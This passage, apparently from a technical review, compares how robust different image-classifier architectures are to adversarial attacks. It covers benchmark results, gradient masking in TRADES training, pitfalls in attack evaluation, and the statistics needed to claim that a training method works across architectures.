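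| WideResNet | 44.13 (3) | 22.55 | 23.68 | 20.88 (14) |
| DenseNet | 44.02 (4) | 22.55 | 21.87 | 19.48 (15) |
| VGG | 41.66 (7) | 26.78 | 31.48 | 25.32 (9) |
| CoAtNet (hybrid) | 39.85 (12) | 33.80 | 42.30 | 32.17 (2) |
| PVTv2 (transformer) | 38.18 (14) | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 (1) |
| ViT (transformer) | 38.00 (15) | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 (3) |
| CvT (hybrid) | 33.67 (17) | 12.75 | 9.25 | 8.76 (20) |

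Residual networks do best under the kind of attack they were trained against but badly under the other two kinds. Architectures that rank high under AutoAttack tend to rank low under all attacks together, with a Spearman's coefficient of about −0.45 between the two rankings. VGG, for example, is 3.74 points behind ResNet under AutoAttack but 11.00 points ahead under all attacks together.

Size does not explain the reversal. The researchers selected three pairs of networks with similar numbers of parameters: ResNeXt and ViT, ResNet and ViTAE (another transformer), and DenseNet and MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between patches without attention or ordinary convolutions. In every pair, the convolutional network is more robust under AutoAttack but less robust under all attacks together.

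Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers often generalise better to new attacks, and that convolutional networks tend to overfit the attack they trained on. CvT came last, so attention alone does not guarantee better generalisation. The relevant ranking depends on the threat model. Against an attacker with the usual ℓ∞ limit, PVTv2 would be a worse choice than any residual network in the table.

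As an explanation, the researchers suggest that the transformers' weights are sparser, meaning that more of them are close to zero. They start from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels. A lower value means that results on the training images are a better guide to results on new ones. For linear classifiers with two classes, adversarial training changes the complexity from R to a value R̂ that satisfies:

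$$\hat R \;\le\; R + \varepsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here d is the number of pixel values, n is the number of training images, and Θ is the limit on the ℓp norm of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so the factor that depends on d is about 55 when p is 2 and 1 when p is 1. Limiting the ℓ1 norm also tends to push weights towards zero, which is how the argument leads to sparsity. The most robust transformers did have many weights near zero, but a bound for linear classifiers cannot show that this is why they resisted the new attacks.

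The shared recipe may also have put some architectures at a disadvantage. The study trained all 20 with AdamW and heavy augmentation, which is closer to the usual recipe for transformers than for ResNets. Pang and colleagues used settings developed for residual networks, and their WideResNet of similar size reached 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, eight points more than the WideResNet in this comparison.

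### Larger networks on ImageNet, and the lightweight exception

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) compared 49 architectures from 15 families on ImageNet. For the main comparison, they trained the networks on ordinary images only and attacked them with budgets as small as 0.5/255. The results therefore show how robust each architecture is without adversarial training.

In most families, including ResNet and RegNetX, larger versions were more robust, but this did not hold reliably for three lightweight families, MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2. As EfficientNets grew, they became less robust to ℓ∞ attacks but more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The larger EfficientNets also take larger images, which gives an attacker more pixels to change.

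A second experiment supports that explanation for EfficientNet. The researchers sampled smaller networks from three large ones, a MobileNetV3 and two ResNets, and varied one feature at a time. Larger input images made the sampled networks less robust in all three groups. Larger networks were more robust in the two ResNet groups but not in the MobileNetV3 group.

Tang and colleagues suggest that simply adding capacity does not help lightweight networks, but the optimiser could also explain their result. They trained all the convolutional networks in the main comparison with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one learning rate for every weight. Switching the largest MobileNetV3 to AdamW raised its clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6% and its accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%. The same switch made ResNet and RegNetX less robust in most tests. If SGD suits MobileNetV3 badly, training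 may have failed to use the larger versions' extra capacity. Repeating the size comparison with AdamW would test this.

### Are transformers more robust?

RobustART's best-known finding is that transformers resist adversarial attacks better than convolutional networks of comparable size. Under AutoAttack, the five most robust models were all versions of the transformers ViT, DeiT and ViTAE. Their advantage was less consistent under other attacks. ViT beat ResNet under AutoAttack but lost to it under FGSM, and DeiT beat ResNeXt under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.5/255 but lost at 2/255.

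The correlation of 0.382 in NAS-RobBench-201 is a reason not to extend this ranking to adversarially trained networks. However, that correlation is for a perturbation budget of 8/255. The ranking of normally trained networks at 0.5/255 may be more informative, because they still classify some attacked images correctly at that budget.

Tang and colleagues also adversarially trained a few of the networks. Clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.8% on ResNet-50 but only from 66.6% to 60.1% on ViT-B/16. They concluded that adversarial training suits transformers better. Part of the difference arises because ViT-B/16 started with low accuracy, having been trained without the heavy augmentation that transformers usually need. With its usual training recipe, ViT-B/16 reached 75.1% clean accuracy after ordinary training.

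The training recipe also determines whether adversarial training improves ViT's clean accuracy. With the plain recipe, a milder version that mixes clean and attacked images equally raised clean accuracy from 66.7% to 70.0%. With the usual transformer recipe, it lowered clean accuracy from 75.1% to 74.7%, even though the attack budget in training was only 0.5/255 instead of 16/255. The attacked images may have helped with the plain recipe because they substituted for the augmentation it lacks.

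### A nine-point gap that comes from the activation function

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, argued that earlier comparisons were unfair because the transformers were larger or were trained differently. They compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million. After 100 epochs of ordinary training on ImageNet, the two had almost the same clean accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%). Under a tiny attack of size 0.001 (about 0.26/255), DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 17.8%, but at 4/255 both fell to 0%.

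The researchers then adversarially trained both with a single-step attack at 4/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD-100 | AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

With their usual activation functions, the transformer DeiT-S has 9.09 points higher accuracy than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack. Giving ResNet-50 the GELU activation that DeiT-S uses raises its accuracy by 9.10 points, closing the gap. Bai and colleagues count the activation function as part of the training recipe, not the architecture, but either way ResNet-50 matched DeiT-S without attention layers.

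The result agrees with earlier ImageNet experiments by Xie, Tan and colleagues, in which smooth activations also made ResNet-50 much more robust. Xie took part in both studies, so they are not fully independent. The benefit might not extend to CIFAR-10, where Pang and colleagues found that GELU, a smooth activation, did slightly worse than ReLU on ResNet-18.

Neither network trained well with the rest of the other's recipe. AdamW made adversarial training collapse on ResNet-50, and heavy augmentation made it unstable. Training DeiT-S with the ResNet recipe of SGD and light augmentation lowered its clean accuracy by 6.6 points and its accuracy under PGD-100 by 8.4 points. Using the ResNet recipe for both networks would therefore have made the transformer look worse than the GELU version of ResNet-50, while using the full transformer recipe for both might have failed to produce a working ResNet.

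DeiT-S also needed a change to its own training recipe. With heavy augmentation from the first epoch, it reached only about 4% accuracy under PGD-5, because the augmented and attacked images were too hard to learn. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. The 4% result has a different cause from catastrophic overfitting, which the compact transformer avoided in the single-step experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues.

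### Changing the input stage and the recipe together

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced ResNet with ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network, and compared ConvNeXt with ViT. Both normally start with a "patch stem", which cuts the image into separate squares, 4 pixels wide in ConvNeXt and 16 in ViT. The researchers also tried a "convolutional stem", a few overlapping convolutions that shrink the image in stages.

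They then improved the recipe one step at a time. They began with 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights, with only basic augmentation. Next, they started from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet images, then added heavy augmentation, and finally extended training to 300 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, in per cent, for versions of similar size. A positive lead means ConvNeXt is ahead.

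| Recipe | ConvNeXt, patch | ViT, patch | Lead | ConvNeXt, conv. | ViT, conv. | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 37.1 | 31.8 | 5.3 | 37.6 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| + ordinary pre-training | 41.6 | 39.1 | 2.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | −2.1 |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 39.2 | 7.3 | 47.5 | 44.0 | 3.5 |
| + 300 epochs | 48.6 | 44.0 | 4.6 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 1.4 |

ConvNeXt leads ViT by 5.3 points at the start and by 1.4 with the full recipe and a convolutional stem. With pre-training and a convolutional stem but no heavy augmentation, ViT leads by 2.1, so stopping at that step would have reversed the conclusion about which architecture is more robust.

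The training recipe matters more than the choice between the two networks. With patch stems, the three changes to training add 11.5 points to ConvNeXt and 12.2 to ViT, more than twice the original gap between them. Replacing the patch stem adds at most 1.0 point to ConvNeXt and between 2.6 and 5.2 to ViT.

Some parts of the recipe carry over between architectures better than others. Pre-training improves both networks by 4.5 to 9.9 points with either stem. Heavy augmentation adds about 5 points to ConvNeXt at 50 epochs but changes ViT by no more than 0.3. ViT then gains about twice as much as ConvNeXt from the longer training. ViT may need more epochs to benefit from heavily augmented images. However, Singh and colleagues did not include a 300-epoch run with basic augmentation, so it is unclear whether the extra epochs help by themselves.

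Pre-training also made heavy augmentation usable. When the researchers tried it on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights, training failed, as it had for earlier groups, who had recommended light augmentation for robust networks. On ConvNeXt, whether that advice held depended on whether the network was pre-trained.

Comparing ViT with a third network in the study, isotropic ConvNeXt, comes close to isolating the effect of attention. Isotropic ConvNeXt has ViT's overall layout, with the same 16-pixel patches and no further shrinking of the image, but uses depthwise convolutions instead of attention. With patch stems, the two stayed within 0.7 points of each other under AutoAttack at every step. ConvNeXt's original 5.3-point lead therefore seems to come mainly from its finer patches and gradual shrinking of the image. With convolutional stems, ViT led isotropic ConvNeXt by 0.9 to 2.5 points,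 so attention may give a small advantage when the input stage is better.

The convolutional stem also weakens the claim that transformers generalise better to new attacks. With the full recipe, it raised ConvNeXt's accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4% under ℓ2 attacks and from 14.9% to 24.5% under ℓ1 attacks, neither of which was used in training. ViT with the same kind of stem was only about two points better than ConvNeXt on each. With patch stems, the two networks were within half a point of each other. A small change at the input can therefore matter more for this kind of generalisation than the choice between convolution and attention, although the experiments did not include the plain ResNets that did badly in the 20-architecture survey.

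### WideResNets dominate the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust networks, ranked by their accuracy under AutoAttack or under a stronger attack where one is known. In April 2026, the leader for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a WRN-94-16 with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. The second-placed network was another WRN-94-16, with an added operation called MeanSparse that removes small variations inside the network. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse.

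Of the 98 robust entries, 74 use a WideResNet, including modified versions and combinations with other networks. Another 19 use other residual networks. The remaining five are three XCiT transformers, one DenseNet and one five-layer convolutional network. No entry uses a VGG or a MobileNet. Almost all the progress recorded for CIFAR-10 is therefore on residual networks.

The best transformer is in 44th place with 57.58%, but this is weak evidence about transformers in general. Recent WideResNet entries at the top used tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic training images, while the XCiT entries date from 2022 and used a different recipe. Comparing networks trained with the same method is more useful. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) has entries for three networks, each trained with 100 million synthetic images. PreAct ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, WRN-28-10 reached 63.38%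 and WRN-70-16 reached 66.10%. Larger networks in this residual family clearly did better, but no entry trains a transformer or a MobileNet on the same images.

The top ImageNet network in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is a transformer, a Swin-L with MeanSparse, which reaches 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. That figure may be too high, since a stronger attack lowered the MeanSparse result on CIFAR-10 by more than two points.

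### The cost in clean accuracy

Leaderboards of robust networks rarely show how accurate the same architecture would be without adversarial training. Bunzel compared all 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary networks, using the difference in clean accuracy:

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} = \text{clean accuracy}_{\text{robust}} - \text{clean accuracy}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

He found a match for 184 of the models, but only 90 of the matches had the same architecture. The other 94 were close substitutes, such as WRN-40-8 for WRN-70-16, which had no published ordinary result. The table gives the mean difference in percentage points, with the number of models in brackets.

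| Ranking | All matches | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | −7.59 (96) | −7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | −3.50 (20) | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | −17.47 (38) | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | −8.52 (30) | −8.52 (30) |

Only two robust models were more accurate on clean images than their matches, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. The drop in clean accuracy was largest on CIFAR-100, where the estimate also depends most on the substitute matches. Excluding the models with substitute matches reduces the estimated drop by 3.51 points, although the ten remaining models may differ from the excluded ones in more than the quality of the match.

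These figures do not show whether adversarial training lowers accuracy more on some architectures than on others. The models also differ in training method, extra data and date, and Bunzel took the results for ordinarily trained networks from published papers and collections of trained networks, each with its own recipe. For many standard ImageNet networks, he used the original results rather than newer ones from improved training. Comparing against a better-trained ordinary ResNet would make the loss look larger without any change in the robust network. Measuring the loss for each architecture would require training an ordinary and a robust version in one laboratory, with good settings for each.

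### Four backbones crossed with four defences

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, June 2026) came closer to such a design. It used four backbones, which were MobileNetV3, ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2 and a CLIP transformer pretrained on images paired with text, with a small classifier added on top. Each backbone was combined with ordinary training, adversarial training, and two defences that clean up the image first, JPEG compression and denoising. With three datasets and four image sizes, this made 192 networks.

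The researchers searched for the smallest change that would fool a network on each image, rather than setting a fixed limit on its size. They report the mean squared change in pixel values (scaled from 0 to 1) that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly, so a higher value means a more robust network. The table gives this value in millionths for images of 64 by 64 pixels. Food-30 contains photographs of 30 kinds of food, and in ResynthDB the task is to tell which of ten image generators made a picture.

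| Backbone | Food-30, ordinary | Food-30, adversarial | Ratio | ResynthDB, ordinary | ResynthDB, adversarial | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 12.5 | 47.1 | 3.8 | 7.50 | 71.1 | 9.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 316 | 23.4 | 6.93 | 51.5 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 3.4 | 6.36 | 34.6 | 5.4 |
| CLIP + classifier | 3.99 | 6.58 | 1.6 | 1.29 | 25.5 | 19.8 |

Adversarial training made every network in the table harder to fool, but the backbone that benefited most varied by task. On Food-30, ResNet-50 gained by far the most and CLIP the least. On ResynthDB, CLIP gained the most in relative terms, and MobileNetV3 ended up the most robust. The measure squares the changes, so ResNet-50's ratio of 23.4 means the typical change to a pixel value had to be almost five times as large to fool the network.

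The three convolutional backbones were within 17% of one another on Food-30 before adversarial training and differed by a factor of eight afterward. Testing only the versions without adversarial training would have missed nearly all of ResNet-50's advantage.

Image size also affected which network was most robust on ResynthDB. Adversarially trained MobileNetV3 came first at 64 and 128 pixels, adversarially trained EfficientNetV2 at 256, and CLIP with JPEG compression at 400. On Food-30, adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust at every size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the most robust architecture depends strongly on the task.

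The training differed from PGD-AT, so these results are less directly comparable with the others. The researchers fine-tuned each network on both clean and attacked images, using an attack that had almost no limit and stopped as soon as it succeeded. They measured robustness only with a gradient-based attack, so gradient masking could have made JPEG compression look stronger than it was. CLIP's image encoder was frozen, so it seems that only the small classifier learned from the attacked images. CLIP's low score on Food-30 is therefore weak evidence about what adversarial training could do for a whole transformer.

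## What a claim of generality across architectures needs

A claim that a training method works on any architecture is a prediction about untested networks. How well experiments support it depends on which architectures, settings and attacks they cover, and on how much the gain varies. Testing more architectures usually helps more than repeating runs on the same few, but networks from one family add less evidence than the same number from different families.

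### Four residual networks are close to a single test

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, describe their method as "not tied to a specific network architecture". The method, calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS), fine-tunes a robust network to resist 21 kinds of attack. Three have ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 limits, and the other 18 include simulated snow, blur and JPEG compression. Training on all 21 at every weight update would be slow, so CAS picks one attack for each update. It gives each attack v a score:

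$$\tilde R_v = \exp(\alpha R_v) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}$$

R_v estimates how useful recent training on attack v has been against both v and the other attacks. N_v is the number of times CAS has picked v, and N is the total number of picks. The second term raises the score of attacks that CAS has rarely tried. CAS picks each attack with probability proportional to its score multiplied by a weight that the user sets.

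Wang and colleagues developed CAS on PreAct ResNet-18. To support the claim that it generalizes across architectures, they ran it on four networks and compared each result with a published result from the MultiRobustBench leaderboard. The robustness score combines results under many attacks at several strengths. Compute is measured in quadrillions of operations.

| Architecture | Leaderboard method | Its score | CAS score | Difference | Its compute | CAS compute |
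|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Manifold regularisation | 58.74 | 61.87 | +3.13 | 39.0 | 28.3 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | E-AT | 52.17 | 51.89 | −0.28 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| WRN-28-10 | MNG-AC | 63.54 | 61.05 | −2.49 | 621.0 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | PAT | 58.49 | 57.17 | −1.32 | 457.0 | 94.8 |

CAS has the higher robustness score only on ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues describe its other results as comparable and note that it needs less compute. That is fair for WRN-28-10 and ResNet-50, where CAS used about a twelfth and a fifth of the compute, respectively. The experiment therefore supports a claim about compute better than one about robustness. The leaderboard method also changes with the architecture, so CAS may have scored higher on ResNet-18 because the method it was compared with there was weaker. Running one baseline on all four networks would have avoided this problem.

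All four networks are residual networks with skip connections, batch normalisation and ordinary convolutions. They differ in depth, width and the order of layers within a block, and ResNet-50 also reduces the number of channels before each 3 by 3 convolution and increases it again afterwards. If CAS needed skip connections, it could succeed on all four and still fail on VGG-16, which has none, and this experiment would not reveal that. The experiment does test whether CAS works on networks of different sizes, which Wang and colleagues also claim.

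Researchers can't sample architectures at random from all possible designs, so they should include some on which the method might plausibly fail. For example, VGG-16 has no skip connections, MobileNet V1 has depthwise convolutions, and a vision transformer has attention layers and usually normalises each image separately instead of using statistics from the whole batch. Researchers should also settle on the list before they see any results, because they may be tempted to leave out a network on which the method did badly.

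Well-known networks differ in many ways, so a failure on MobileNet would not show which feature was responsible. Modified networks, such as the ResNet-18 that Dbouk and Shanbhag built with depthwise separable convolutions, can help identify the cause. Testing both kinds would show whether a method works on networks that people use and, if it doesn't, where to look for the reason.

### Unchanged settings and retuned settings

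A fixed-setting replication shows what happens when someone applies a method to a new architecture using the method's published settings. Many engineers would do that, so a failure matters to them even if better settings would have prevented it. The failure does not show that the method itself is unsuitable. A retuned replication shows what the method and the baseline can each achieve with settings chosen for the new architecture, but someone without the resources to tune may not be able to get the same improvement.

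Testing a method on a new architecture both with its original settings and after retuning is more informative than doing either alone, because a method that beats the baseline only after retuning still works on the new architecture but needs different settings.

The CAS comparison falls between the two. Wang and colleagues trained all four networks with the configuration they had released, while the leaderboard methods used settings chosen by their own developers. CAS might therefore do better on WRN-28-10 with settings chosen for that network, and the 2.49-point deficit may overstate how far it falls behind.

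Retuning is fair only if the method and the baseline get the same tuning effort, since trying more settings raises the best score even when the settings are equally good. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the best of ten equally good settings will score about 0.38 points above their average by luck alone. A researcher who tries ten settings for a new method and one for the baseline could therefore report a gain of about 0.38 points even if the method does nothing.

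Retraining the chosen setting from new random starts and reporting only the new runs removes this luck. It doesn't remove the real benefit of a longer search, so the baseline still needs an equal budget. An equal budget can mean the same number of training runs or the same amount of compute, and these can differ considerably. CAT trains two networks at once, so with equal compute it could try only about half as many settings as PGD-AT. Researchers should say which kind of budget they used.

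Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained networks with six backbones to tell real faces from manipulated ones. For the versions pre-trained on face recognition, an automatic search chose the learning rates and weight decay separately for each backbone. It chose a weight decay of about 0.000004 for DeiT-S and 0.004 for Swin-T, a thousandfold difference between two transformers. The difference doesn't prove that each transformer needs its own value, because accuracy may barely change across much of that range.

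Mamede and colleagues also ran extra trials when the first settings did not train reliably. That is sensible when the aim is to get every detector working, but in a comparison of two training methods, the baseline would need the same extra trials.

### MobileNetV2 beats ResNet-20 under one attack and loses under another

Even well-chosen settings are of little use if the attack is too weak to measure robustness. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD and tested them with several attacks. The table gives their accuracy in per cent and the change from PGD-20 to CW in percentage points.

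| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW, 20 steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 76.67 | 49.34 | 43.12 | 39.78 | −3.34 |
| EfficientNet | 76.10 | 49.02 | 45.41 | 46.39 | +0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.97 | 53.41 | 44.42 | 30.24 | −14.18 |
| WRN-34-10 | 85.85 | 54.94 | 44.45 | 26.58 | −17.87 |

MobileNetV2 leads ResNet-20 by 1.30 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 9.54 points under CW. From PGD-20 to CW, WRN-34-10 drops even more than MobileNetV2, while EfficientNet, which uses blocks similar to MobileNetV2's, does not drop.

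Gradient masking could explain the two large drops. PGD normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The derivative of that loss with respect to the correct class's score z_y is p_y − 1, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the network is extremely confident, p_y is so close to 1 that the derivative all but disappears, and rounding can turn it into zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even if a permitted change would fool the network. A CW loss uses the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score:

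$$L_{\text{CW}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to z_y is always −1, so it doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. CW could therefore find adversarial examples that PGD misses on MobileNetV2 and WRN-34-10. These two networks have the highest clean accuracy and may be more confident than the others.

Architecture alone can't be the cause, because the same designs have done much better in other experiments. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, MobileNetV2 trained with PGD-AT had 46.01% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes an attack based on score gaps. If gradient masking occurred in the 2022 networks, it probably came from how Huang and colleagues trained them.

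The CW attack itself also looks unusual. In another test, Huang and colleagues removed the finest detail from images before ResNet-20 classified them. Removing only a little raised accuracy under CW from 39.78% to 61.06%, but under PGD-20 from 43.12% to just 43.76%. The CW changes must have been fragile, as they would be if the attack stopped just after the label changed. The original CW attack tends to behave like this because it searches for a small ℓ2 change:

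$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i,\; 0\Big)$$

Here z is computed from the altered image x + δ, and the constant c sets the weight given to fooling the network relative to keeping the change small. Huang and colleagues don't state the value of c or which version of the attack they used. The original version has no ℓ∞ limit, so some of its changes could exceed the 8/255 allowed for PGD. Carlini and colleagues point out that the success rate is the wrong measure for an attack without a limit, and that researchers should report the size of the changes instead.

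Accuracy also changed oddly when Huang and colleagues rounded ResNet-20's weights to 4 bits each. It fell from 43.12% to 38.75% under PGD-20 but rose from 39.78% to 43.81% under CW. Two attacks with the same limit could disagree like this, but the disagreement would also be unsurprising if CW had a different limit or a poorly chosen constant. A reporting error, such as a wrong setting for one network or figures in the wrong row, is also possible.

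Someone with the trained networks could settle the matter with a few checks:

- Measure the largest pixel change in each CW image. Any success that needed more than 8/255 doesn't count.
- Run PGD within 8/255 using the score-gap loss and at least ten random starts. If MobileNetV2's accuracy falls to about 30%, the cross-entropy loss had made PGD too weak.
- Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. At this budget on CIFAR-10, gradient attacks can need 100 to 1,000 steps, so 20 may be too few.
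- Run an attack without gradients, such as Square Attack. It should break fewer images than PGD, and if it breaks many that PGD could not, the gradients are misleading.

Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

N is the number of test images and A is the set of attacks. The term in the sum is 1 if the network f labels the image correctly after attack a and 0 otherwise. If the CW attack did respect the limit, this combined accuracy is at most 30.24% for MobileNetV2 and 39.78% for ResNet-20. These are upper bounds, so either network could have the higher combined accuracy. Carlini and colleagues consider it unhelpful to conclude that one network is better under one attack and another is better under a second attack.

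The results therefore give no good reason to prefer either network, but they show why researchers need to check the attack on every architecture they test. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest on all networks, so PGD settings that work on a ResNet may be too weak on another architecture. They also urge researchers to release code and trained networks. In one large re-evaluation of published defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

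### TRADES can look more robust than it is

Gradient masking can also appear in one training run and not in the next. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with TRADES, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. Here are the accuracies of two of the networks, in per cent.

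| Training run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| With gradient masking | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The network with gradient masking looks better on clean images and under PGD-10 but has only about half the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so a researcher who used only PGD would choose the wrong network. Square Attack succeeds on far more images than PGD does, which suggests that the gradients are misleading.

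The training attack in TRADES is designed to increase the same difference in predictions that the loss penalises. Li and colleagues suggest that training can therefore lower the penalty by making the attack's gradients useless (gradient masking), without making the network robust. In support, they found that the gradient from the penalty term spiked when the masking began, while the gradient from the ordinary loss stayed fairly stable. Earlier researchers found a similar problem with adversarial logit pairing.

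How often masking occurs depends on the settings. Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100 with a penalty weight λ of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, masking occurred in all ten runs with batches of 128 images, in seven of ten with 256 and in none with 512. With λ at 1, it occurred in every run at all three batch sizes. With the usual λ of 6, it occurred in one run of 30.

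Masking was much rarer on CIFAR-10, occurring in one of six runs at λ = 1 and in none at λ = 3 or 6. Published CIFAR-10 comparisons that use λ = 6 and AutoAttack are therefore unlikely to be affected. But someone retuning TRADES for a new architecture may try lower values of λ and, if they evaluate with PGD, may pick a masked network as the best. Li and colleagues used only ResNet-18, so it is unknown whether VGG or MobileNet would be more prone to masking.

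Masking can be detected during training with a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

$$\text{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\; \nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle$$

FOSC estimates how much further the loss would rise if the attack moved from x^k, the image it has reached after k steps, to the best permitted point, assuming the loss is linear. A value near zero means the attack can raise the loss only slightly more. In the masked runs, FOSC jumped while accuracy under PGD-10 changed only slightly.

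Li and colleagues then used FOSC to correct the training. When FOSC exceeded a threshold, they added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, and they never saved a checkpoint with a high FOSC. With the seeds that had produced masked networks, average robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of normal runs.

### Choosing checkpoints and repeating runs

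Researchers should choose checkpoints using validation images, and use the test images only once the choice is final. They should apply the same rule to the method and the baseline on every architecture. A rule based only on PGD-10 favours networks that mask their gradients, which is the weakness Li and colleagues found. Running Square Attack on a few hundred validation images for the leading checkpoints, or rejecting checkpoints with a high FOSC, would reduce this risk with little extra computation.

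A small validation set is usually enough to choose a checkpoint. With 1,000 images and an accuracy of about 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the set can't reliably separate two checkpoints with similar accuracy. But picking the slightly worse one does little harm, as Rice and colleagues found with a validation set of that size.

Repeating the training with several seeds shows how much a result depends on chance. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues report that CAS has an average robust accuracy of 51.79% and E-AT 51.50%, over 21 attacks weighted by importance. Each figure is the mean of five runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.33 points respectively. The 0.29-point difference has a standard error of 0.22, so it could easily be due to chance. On the leaderboard's score, which weights the attacks differently, E-AT leads by 0.28 on the same architecture.

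Individual runs are worth reporting alongside the mean. If seven of ten runs are masked, as with TRADES at one of the settings above, the mean falls between the results of the masked and unmasked runs and doesn't describe either group.

### How much a few architectures can show

Suppose that researchers train a method and its baseline n times each on architecture j. The measured gain is the difference between the two average robust accuracies:

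$$G_j = \bar R_{\text{method},j} - \bar R_{\text{baseline},j}$$

G_j varies for two reasons. The true gain differs between architectures, with a standard deviation τ, and each training run differs by chance, with a standard deviation σ. Averaging n runs reduces the variance from chance to σ²/n for the method and the same for the baseline. If the researchers average the gains on k architectures, the standard error of that average is:

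$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2/n}{k}}$$

Increasing the number of runs n reduces only the second term, while increasing the number of architectures k reduces both. As an illustration, suppose τ is 0.6 points and σ is 0.25.

| Architectures | Runs of each method per architecture | Total training runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 30 | 180 | 0.35 |
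| 6 | 3 | 36 | 0.26 |

Increasing the number of runs per architecture from 3 to 30 takes 162 more training runs and barely changes the standard error, while adding three architectures takes only 18 more and lowers it by about 30%. More runs per architecture are still worthwhile when the question is whether a method works on one particular network, or when σ is large compared with τ.

The standard deviation of the measured gains already includes both τ and σ, so dividing it by √k gives the standard error without needing to know either. CAT's gains over TRADES on ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNet average 1.26 points, with a standard error of 0.29. With only three architectures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 2.49 points. Even that interval may be too favourable, because the researchers developed CAT on ResNet-18, where its gain was largest.

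A positive average doesn't guarantee a gain on the next architecture. Suppose a method has an average gain of 1 point over six architectures, with the τ and σ used above and three runs each. The average is almost four standard errors above zero. The gain on a new architecture is less certain because it varies around the average, with a combined standard deviation of:

$$\sqrt{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2} = \sqrt{0.6^2+0.26^2} \approx 0.65$$

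If the gains follow a normal distribution, the method still has about a 6% chance of doing harm on the new architecture.

### Related architectures and shared test images

The formula for the standard error treats the architectures as independent, which related networks are not. If the true gains on any two of the k networks have a correlation ρ, the networks provide as much information about the average gain as this many independent ones (ignoring chance differences between runs):

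$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

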